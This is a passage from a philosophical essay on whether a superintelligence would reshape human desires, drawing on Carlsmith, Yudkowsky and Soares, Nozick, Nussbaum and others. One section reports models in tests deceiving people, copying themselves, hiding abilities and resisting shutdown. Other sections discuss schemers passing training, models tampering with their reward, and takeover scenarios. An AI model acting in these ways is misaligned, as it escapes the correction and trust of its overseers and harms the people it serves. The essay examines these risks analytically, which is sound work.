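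In the discussion under the essay, several people defended a version of counting that gives simpler goals more weight. If each extra yes-or-no detail in a goal's description halves the goal's weight, a goal with ten extra details weighs 1,024 times less than one without them. But there are 1,024 ways to fill in ten details, so the variants together weigh as much as the simple goal. Counting goals this way is closely related to favouring simple ones, and it correctly predicts that the network learns to add, because addition is much simpler than nearly all the rules that merely fit the examples.

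The defenders think goals are a harder case than addition. Very simple wrong rules, such as always answering 7, fail the addition examples, so addition is about the simplest rule that passes. But a clever enough schemer would pass its training whatever its goal was, even if it only wanted everything to be black. The simplest goal that passes would then need not be the one its developers intended.

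Others answered that training works much better in practice than the counting argument suggests. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a system on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. But that system was far too simple to scheme. One defender of the counting argument conceded that it is negligible evidence if scheming is unlikely for other reasons, and that deception takes extra computation, which may make training less likely to produce it. I think the real disagreement is over whether future systems will scheme, and counting can't settle that.

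Counting arguments would give little reason to expect reshaping even if their defenders were right, because a goal picked more or less at random, with or without a preference for simple goals, would rarely concern humans. Reshaping becomes a serious possibility because training isn't random. AI systems learn from human writing and human ratings, so their goals may well concern people. But the same training also makes them more likely to behave as their developers intended.

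### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case on human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left the most surviving descendants, but people ended up wanting ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception. Training an AI also selects for behaviour, so it might produce wants that nobody could predict.

Carlsmith points out that natural selection could never have given people the explicit goal of having as many descendants as possible, because until recently nobody had that concept. An AI, by contrast, learns what "helpful" and "honest" mean from an enormous amount of human text before developers start rewarding it for being helpful and honest. Developers can also deliberately test for unwanted motives and correct them, which natural selection could not do.

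Carlsmith accepts that knowing what honesty is doesn't make a system care about it. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that new options expose previously hidden differences. Our ancestors' desire for sex led to children quite reliably until people invented contraception. A superintelligence would constantly have new options, so it would keep encountering situations unlike its training.

Carlsmith thinks this may exaggerate the jump. Developers might raise a system's abilities only while it has no chance to do harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it important work. That could help a careful company, though the approach is harder to follow if competitors are less careful. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains more generally that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the analogy instead of offering a testable theory.

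Evolution also seems to have made the broad outline of human wants fairly predictable. Someone who knew that our ancestors needed energy and surviving children could have guessed that people would like rich food and love their children, though not that they would invent sucralose. Predicting that a superintelligence would reshape people takes more detail than the first kind of guess and less than the second. It requires the broad prediction that the superintelligence's goals will concern people, and the more specific one that those goals will be wrong in a way that alters people without replacing them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the details are unpredictable, that counts against any confident forecast of reshaping.

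### Does a trained system maximise anything?

The inference from optimisation to reshaping also assumes that a superintelligence would compare whole futures and steer toward the best one. Developers train systems to do well at tasks, and it isn't obvious that this training produces a system that behaves this way.

Belrose and Pope think that talk of an AI's goals is just a way of describing patterns in its behaviour. They imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for a large number of operation plans, estimates the risk that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, they expect it to pick ones that merely exploit flaws in the estimate, such as cleaning the operating room over and over and never operating, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. Similarly, a program that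 searched for the replies with the highest predicted user delight might find strange flattery rather than a scheme for breeding delighted users. The example shows that a program can search for high-scoring plans without having a goal about the world. But a system that understood the world well enough to take it over would probably be harder to fool with a bad plan.

Yudkowsky has argued that powerful systems will act like consistent maximisers because anything else is wasteful. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. It starts with a plum and pays a penny each time to swap it for a pear, the pear for an apple and the apple for a plum. It ends up with a plum again, having lost three pennies. Carlsmith doubts that much follows from such examples. An agent that follows rules can still avoid such loops, and the losses may be too small to matter. He remarks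 that people who want to succeed usually gain more from charisma and energy than from perfectly consistent preferences.

A rule against doing something differs from a goal of minimising it. In Carlsmith's example, somebody with a rule against lying won't lie now, even if this means she will tell five lies later. If her goal were to minimise lies, she would tell one now to avoid the five. Similarly, a system with a rule against changing what people want without their agreement would not make such changes itself, but a system with the goal of minimising them might ban advertising, keep children away from persuasive parents and sedate anyone who was good at changing minds.

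Rules may also tolerate errors better. A program can recognise cats in photographs reliably even if its concept of a cat differs a little from ours. If it had to produce the most catlike picture possible, the search would tend to find the errors in that concept. Carlsmith thinks that rejecting bad plans is more like recognising cats. A system with a slightly wrong concept of an objection might still do all right at rejecting every plan people would object to, but one with a slightly wrong concept of contentment would probably do badly at creating the most contented human possible.

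Companies will want AIs that pursue results over years, such as making money. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mind with a huge mix of preferences to have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. Carlsmith replies that a system might have some reason to take over the world but decide against it because its other motives are stronger. He also sees little commercial demand for AIs that care about the whole future of the universe.

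The main weakness of rules is that a system with an ambitious goal will look for ways around them. If it may not use drugs or surgery to make people like paste, it could close restaurants one at a time until people got used to paste. The system might also break a rule for a large gain if the rule carries too little weight, and it may become too cautious to be useful if the rule carries too much. Carlsmith therefore relies partly on people restricting what an AI can do, and he is most hopeful about systems that are not yet far beyond human ability. A superintelligence in full control would, by definition, be free of those restrictions.

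The AIs that Carlsmith wants people to build follow instructions and don't take over, so a system that took over probably wasn't one of them. Good behaviour among AI systems in general would then be weak evidence about how that system would behave. This doesn't apply to a system that people deliberately put in control, whose rules might still hold.

Some researchers would rather give AIs motives like our own. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes considers modelling the motives of a future brain-like AI on people's inborn social and moral drives. He reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, though nobody yet knows what code would give them such motives. Such motives might well make extinction less likely, but it is less clear that they would prevent reshaping, since humans reshape other animals,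 as in breeding pugs, and routinely try to improve one another.

### What present models seem to want

In his essay, Carlsmith reviews how AI models had misbehaved up to November 2025. In tests, some had deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hidden their abilities or resisted being shut down. They mostly did so for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task, being helpful or avoiding harm, and perhaps sometimes because they valued power or survival for its own sake. He had seen no especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal of its own. But some of the reasoning that models wrote out in tests by OpenAI and Apollo, a company that studies scheming, gave him a creepy impression of an alien mind.

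None of these motives is a settled preference about what people should want or enjoy. Helpfulness comes closest, because a system could misread it as a goal of making people satisfied. Carlsmith also argues that if bad behaviour counts as evidence that training fails, good behaviour should count as evidence that it works, and models have often behaved well in situations that training didn't cover. He warns that this could change quickly, and the survey doesn't cover later models.

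*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* mentions signs that some models seek whatever training rewards, such as a high score from a grader. It suggests that developers give such models the score in many cases, because doing so takes almost no resources. If such a model had full control, it would probably just tamper with its own reward, unless the score had to come from human judges.

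### Would the argument condemn our own descendants?

The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning about AI would also apply to our descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict what an AI will want long after its training, that most of what it could want would lead it to kill us, and that it would probably feel no joy. Hanson replies that culture and natural selection will change our descendants too, who will be far more powerful than we are, so the same reasoning implies that they will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker. He doesn't believe this, so he rejects the reasoning.

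Some people told him that AI differs because it might change faster. He replied that culture also changes what people value fairly fast, and that he doesn't see why clock time should matter. Others said that human desires are less pliable than an AI's, but he thinks culture makes people quite pliable. He also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, and that people would lose all influence after an early stage. They might have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward the ones that behave well. (This last doubt is really about whether a system would gain supreme control.)

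A reply under Hanson's post, apparently from one of the book's authors, compares minds to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, and random changes will ruin one, but a skilled engineer can change the design and keep it running. Similarly, beings who value joy can deliberately create others who value it.

I think this answers part of the objection. Human descendants also inherit some of our wants and pleasures. However much culture changes, babies still lick their lips at sweet tastes, and children still want company. Carlsmith notes that the usual arguments for the fragility of value would also imply that small differences between humans lead to disaster, but that AIs differ from us far more than we differ from one another. Still, Hanson is right that unplanned change needn't be ruinous, since nobody has engineered the slow changes in human culture and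 they haven't made people joyless.

The woman with the porridge is herself a changed descendant, with a human brain and human pleasures. Like most people alive today, she wants different things from her great-grandparents, and that change required no superintelligence. The claim depends on what steers the change. Parents try to correct changes that make their children miserable, while a system with supreme control would correct whatever moved people away from the state it preferred. It would keep correcting because it optimises, but which state it preferred would depend on its goal alone.

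The table shows what different goals predict if the system already has supreme control.

| Type of goal | What optimisation predicts for humans | What one must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated to people, such as digits of pi or titanium cubes | Extinction, or neglect if people aren't in the way | The goal is open-ended enough to make people's matter worth taking |
| Satisfying people, scored by the desires they end up with | Reshaping toward whatever is easiest to satisfy | Changing people takes less than serving them, and other minds don't count instead |
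| Nearly all human values, but not novelty | Reshaping that removes boredom | Training came close to human values, and existing people still matter to the system |
| A taste for a certain kind of human | Reshaping, replacement, or new humans made elsewhere | Altered humans suit the system better than any substitute, and it won't leave the originals alone |
| A high score from a grader | The system secures its own score, and people may die if they threaten it | Reshaping follows only if the score must come from living human judges |
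| A limited amount of something | People may be left alone | The system stops when it has enough, and doesn't gather resources to make sure |
| A project pursued under a rule against changing people without their agreement | No deliberate reshaping except what people accept | The rule has enough weight and covers every method the system can invent |
| Following instructions | Whatever the people giving instructions ask for, including reshaping | The system goes on obeying when nobody can make it |

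## Whether contented people would have been wronged

Suppose a superintelligence has reshaped people and they like the result. One of them, Ruth, used to sing in a choir and eat with the same five friends every Sunday. The system altered her brain while she slept, and now she wants neither music nor friends. She sorts coloured tiles into patterns and enjoys it as much as she enjoyed singing. She remembers her old life clearly and would refuse to go back to it.

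Whether Ruth is worse off and whether the system wronged her are different questions. A surgeon who takes out a sleeping stranger's appendix may do him a lot of good, but she still has no right to operate without asking. Even if Ruth has lost nothing, she could have a complaint about how the change came about, or about anyone having the power to make it.

### Is Ruth worse off?

Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse. By that standard Ruth has lost nothing, and if she enjoys the tiles slightly more than she enjoyed singing, she is better off. A hedonist could still object that her friends miss her, but the system could change them too, so that they don't.

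Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, and Ruth wants tiles and has them. Parfit objected to simply adding up satisfied desires. He imagined somebody offering to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure and does no harm. You would wake every morning with an intense desire for an injection, and you would always have a supply. If we add up satisfied desires, the addiction improves your life by one strong, satisfied desire a day, which hardly anybody believes. Desire theorists can avoid this result by counting only desires about one's life as a whole, since most people would rather not live as addicts. But the system changed Ruth's desires about her life as a whole too. To conclude that she is worse off, desire theorists would have to count what she wanted before that winter, and then they would also have to count the childhood ambitions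 that everybody outgrows.

According to objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether they want them or not. Ruth has lost her friends, so by these theories she is worse off. Most people probably expect this answer, but someone has to decide what belongs on the list. Music is a doubtful entry, because plenty of people who don't care for it live well. A superintelligence with such a list could also reshape what people enjoy, for instance by removing their interest in football because it ranks philosophy higher.

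A superintelligence built on hedonism or a simple desire theory would have a satisfaction goal, and it could treat Ruth exactly as that theory implies it should. People who find the result appalling have some reason to doubt the theory, though they may only dislike unfamiliar lives.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank and believed they were real. He expected readers to refuse to plug in. He thought people want to write a novel, not just feel as though they had. If he was right, people care about more than pleasure.

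People might also refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency that psychologists call status quo bias. In an experiment published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and to choose whether to leave. Roughly half wanted to stay when told nothing about their real lives, and most did when told that they were really in prison. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, far more of them should have left. Still, about half were willing to give up everything they knew for a real life they knew nothing about, so contact with reality apparently matters to some extent.

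Nozick's machine is also less like Ruth's case than it seems, because her tiles are real and nobody has deceived her about them. Nozick also imagined a transformation machine, which would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be. That is closer to her case, but Ruth didn't choose what to become. Status quo bias, the preference for how things already are, may partly explain both why we would recoil from her life and why she would refuse to go back to her old one.

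### Wants that fit what is on offer

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes, so he decides they are too green. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) to ask why people's wants should settle who gets what, if people adjust their wants to what they can get. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he couldn't have them, yet a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping them from him. Elster calls a want of this kind an adaptive preference.

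Women who accept bad treatment are a more serious example. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2012), opens with a passage in which a doctor is upset by the filthy women's quarters of a house because he thinks they cause the women constant pain. A woman corrects him, explaining that people who think little of themselves don't find neglect unjust, so it doesn't hurt them. Nussbaum also describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought that abuse was bad but part of a woman's lot. After she left, she developed firm views about her bodily integrity, and she now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

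The economist Amartya Sen makes a similar point about poor people, who may learn to be pleased with very little when they have no hope of more. Someone who measures only their satisfaction will overlook what they lack. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* calls this a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of welfare.

Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* separates Elster's complaint, that such wants aren't autonomous, from Sen and Nussbaum's. Elster's complaint concerns where a want came from, and it applies to Ruth with some force because somebody else put her wants in her head, whereas the fox at least fooled himself. She also wasn't adjusting to a lack of music, since her choir still meets on Tuesdays.

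Sen and Nussbaum's complaint depends on whether Ruth is deprived. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* explains that their approach considers what people have reason to value as well as what they do value. Ruth arguably has reason to value friends. But Nussbaum mostly asks what people are able to do, and nobody would stop Ruth from going to dinner on Sunday. She just can't bring herself to want to. It's hard to say whether that leaves her able to have friends.

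In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Nussbaum never clearly says what makes a preference adaptive. Without a definition, theorists can call any preference they dislike adaptive.

Many adaptive preferences are sensible. Someone who can't afford the opera and takes up birdwatching needn't be fooling himself. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences that philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing, and it uses the person's own endorsement to identify them. This test works for the birdwatcher, whose lack of money didn't affect his ability to judge birdwatching, but it fails for Ruth because the system could have installed her endorsement along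 with her love of tiles.

Vasanti's acceptance of her marriage faded once she had another way to live, and the fox would probably want the grapes again if the branch fell. Such a change is often the best sign that a want was only an adjustment to limited options. Thorough enough brain surgery would prevent the change, so Ruth's steadiness doesn't show that her wants are more truly her own than Vasanti's were.

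### Why agreeing afterwards settles so little

If the system makes everybody approve of what it did, Ruth would approve of a terrible change as readily as a good one, so the system can't defend the change by pointing out that she approves. By contrast, a hypothetical treatment for depression leaves 90 percent of patients grateful when it helps them and 30 percent grateful when it harms them. A patient's gratitude then triples the odds that the treatment helped, since 0.9 divided by 0.3 is 3. For Ruth, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and her approval doesn't change the odds that the system did her good.

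Her wishes still matter for how to treat her now. She is a real person who enjoys her life, and changing her back against her will would repeat what the system did to the singer. Her approval can't justify the original change because it came afterward, but it may well be enough to make undoing the change wrong.

Agreement given beforehand looks more promising, because the singer's mind was still her own. But in *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change both what a person knows and what she cares about, so she can't judge them in advance by imagining them. Her examples include having a first child and, more fancifully, becoming a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires might all say it's marvellous, but becoming vampires may have changed what they care about. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want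 to discover what the new life is like, instead of trying to calculate how good it will be. On this view, Ruth could have agreed to become a tile-sorter, but only as a gamble.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, thinks people can still calculate whether to accept such a change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats the decision as one made by a group of the person's past, present and future selves, each with some weight. Suppose the singer values a life of singing at 8 and a life of sorting tiles at 0, while the tile-sorter she would become values a life of sorting tiles at 10. If the selves after the change have a share w of the total weight, accepting scores 10w. Refusing scores 8, because she stays a singer. She should accept only if w is greater than 0.8.

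The weights still have to be chosen, which raises the same problem that designers of a satisfaction goal face in deciding whose desires count. If each self were weighted by the years it lived, and Ruth lived to 80, changing her at 60 would give a w of 0.25 and the singer would win, while changing her at 10 would give 0.875 and the tile-sorter would win. This weighting therefore favours altering people as children, before they have had much chance to object. It would be unwise to let the system choose the weights.

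The singer's agreement might settle the matter if she knew roughly what she would lose, understood that the rest was a gamble, and could say no without losing anything else. The system must also not have prepared her to say yes. If it changed her in twenty small steps, she would already be mostly a product of its earlier changes when she agreed to the last one.

### The kind master

Some people look forward to machines taking care of them. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak has said people would want to be the family pet. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that living as pets would be a disaster for human freedom, however kind the owner.

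Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which you are free if nobody dominates you. One person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in her choices and she has no control over whether he does. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, illustrates this with Pettit's example of a bridled horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider could pull the reins at any moment. A friendly superintelligence might consult people about everything and do as they asked. Sparrow replies that citizens can keep a government in check because they could ultimately overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. People would still live as they wished only because the system allowed it.

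Pettit's theory has a good answer to the defence that Ruth doesn't mind. On his view, a prisoner whose jailer makes him love the cell is still unfree, because the jailer still controls whether he can leave. If freedom only meant that nothing blocks what a person wants, the jailer would have freed him by changing what he wants.

The usual objection is that the theory finds domination nearly everywhere. It would count a gentle giant who could beat up his neighbours but never does, and a nurse who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a possible reply, that people lack the relevant power if others would punish them for using it. Most nurses and giants would then not count as dominating anyone, but a superintelligence with supreme control still would, because nobody could punish it. Marilyn Friedman suggests that only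 actual or attempted interference dominates, which would exempt a system that left people alone but not the one that altered Ruth.

Luck objects that God would have even more unchecked power over people than the machine would. God's goodness wouldn't remove the domination, any more than the machine's friendliness would. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Some readers will accept that conclusion, but Luck expects that many won't.

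Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much as they can have while leaving a dominator able to step in for the right reasons. In one of his imagined futures, a superintelligence that can't act against human interests gives people technologies that make them decadent. They develop strange new desires and attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In another, the superintelligence can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, although the machine dominates people in it. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that children are better off when their parents have some power over them, because they can't get adequate care and intimacy otherwise.

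Luck's futures show that domination can be worthwhile, but not that it is harmless. His machine also intervenes to save millions of aliens, whereas Ruth's choir wasn't threatening anybody. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

Philosophers also disagree about what is wrong with having a master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) discusses a critic who would replace the ideal of non-domination with that of being nobody's inferior. If the critic is right, whether a machine's rule wrongs people depends largely on whether the machine can be their social superior, as a lord can, or is more like a dangerous river they have to live beside.

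Either way, Sparrow's complaint applies to everyone under the system, including those of Ruth's neighbours whom the system never changed, so it can't explain why her case seems worse than theirs. Her case presumably differs because the system used its power on the part of her that would have objected.

### Changes people already welcome

Changing somebody's desires can't be wrong in itself, or nearly all parents would be doing wrong by shaping what their children want without asking first. Therapists help patients stop wanting to avoid dogs or crowds, and some patients take drugs that weaken their cravings for food or alcohol.

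The philosopher David Pearce goes much further in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), where he argues that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all animals that can feel it. He reasons that natural selection gave animals pain because it helped their genes to spread, and that this gives people no duty to keep it. His redesigned people would still have better and worse moods, which would serve the purpose that pain serves now, but even the worse ones would be pleasant. He also thinks that people could keep their existing tastes and attachments, in which case Ruth would still be singing, but more happily.

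There is some evidence, though from only one person, that people can live good lives with very little suffering. In 2019, researchers described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose rare mutation leaves her almost without pain or anxiety. She is cheerful and had a career and a family. But she has also burned herself and noticed only when she smelled burning, which shows why Pearce's milder moods would have to reliably warn people of harm.

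Pearce's strongest point is that leaving the human reward structure alone also harms people. Millions live with depression or chronic pain they never chose. If a superintelligence could safely relieve them but didn't out of respect for human nature, many of them would have reason to complain.

Bostrom asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what people would live for if machines did all the work and people could adjust their own minds. They could easily remove the feeling of boredom, but he argues that their lives might still be boring, because a person could be fascinated forever by something trivial. Ruth may be such a person. Bostrom treats pleasure as a large part of a good future, but he looks for things to add to it, such as rich experiences, activities worth doing for their own sake, and purposes that connect people to one another and to their traditions. Making people easier to fascinate might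 be welcome if they still had something worth being fascinated by.

### Telling good changes from bad ones

When people welcome a treatment, they have usually agreed to it beforehand with some idea of what will happen, and they can usually stop. The treatment is also for their benefit, even though the doctor gets paid. The system altered Ruth for its own purposes, without telling her, asking for her consent or giving her a way to stop. It therefore wronged her, even if hedonists are right that she is no worse off.

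The purpose of a change is often the hardest of these features to judge from outside. Jones compares two uses of sensors in older people's homes. Some companies offer systems that watch for falls or unusual routines and trigger an intervention. His own group at Swansea University instead gave the data back to the occupants, as heat maps, physical objects and AI-written stories, so that they could make sense of their own lives. The sensors might be identical, but only the second use puts the occupants in charge.

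Good design doesn't guarantee that a system will serve the user. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) answers a critic who fears that AI advisers could manipulate their users where power is unequal. He says his blueprint should rule out third-party interference if developers follow it. Nobody could force a superintelligence in full control to follow that blueprint or any other, and people might not notice a breach. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of governance have always assumed that rulers and ruled are roughly equal in understanding, and that a superintelligence would break this assumption.

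Reversibility also has to mean more than a switch, because Ruth could have a button beside her bed that restores her love of singing and never press it. A change that wears off would be a much better safeguard. If her old wants came back for a month every year, she would remember both lives and could decide whether to go on with the tiles. Something like this happened to Mr. B., who ignored Johnny Cash whenever his stimulator's batteries ran down. The system wouldn't have determined Ruth's choice, though the choice would still be imperfect evidence because memories of pleasure fade.

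In a harder case, a widower who has thought about it for two years asks the system to take away his grief. The change lasts six months, after which he grieves again for a week and can choose whether to renew it. The system also benefits, because he will need less looking after, but that needn't rule out the change any more than a doctor's fee rules out treatment. The change seems acceptable if the system would still have helped had it meant more work, and if it did nothing to make him ask, such as closing the café where he met other widowers. His daughter may think that grief is part of loving her mother, and she may be right, but the decision is his because the grief is his.

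The question is harder still for unborn children, because they can't consent. Suppose the system offers to alter the genes of every child in a country so that they rarely feel despair, and the parents vote for it. The change would be permanent, but nobody consents to the genes they get now either, and some children inherit a strong tendency to despair. A reasonable substitute for consent is to ask whether the change would suit many different lives or only one that is convenient for somebody else. A child who rarely despairs could still become a cellist, a monk or a lawyer, whereas breeding children to like small rooms would mainly suit a system that planned to build small homes.

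By that standard the offer looks good, and Pearce would presumably accept it. But despair may be part of what makes people revolt against unbearable conditions, in which case removing it would make every later generation easier to rule. The parents could reduce this danger by insisting that some families stay unaltered, so that somebody would still notice if life became unbearable. If the system has supreme control, though, those families will stay unaltered only as long as it lets them.
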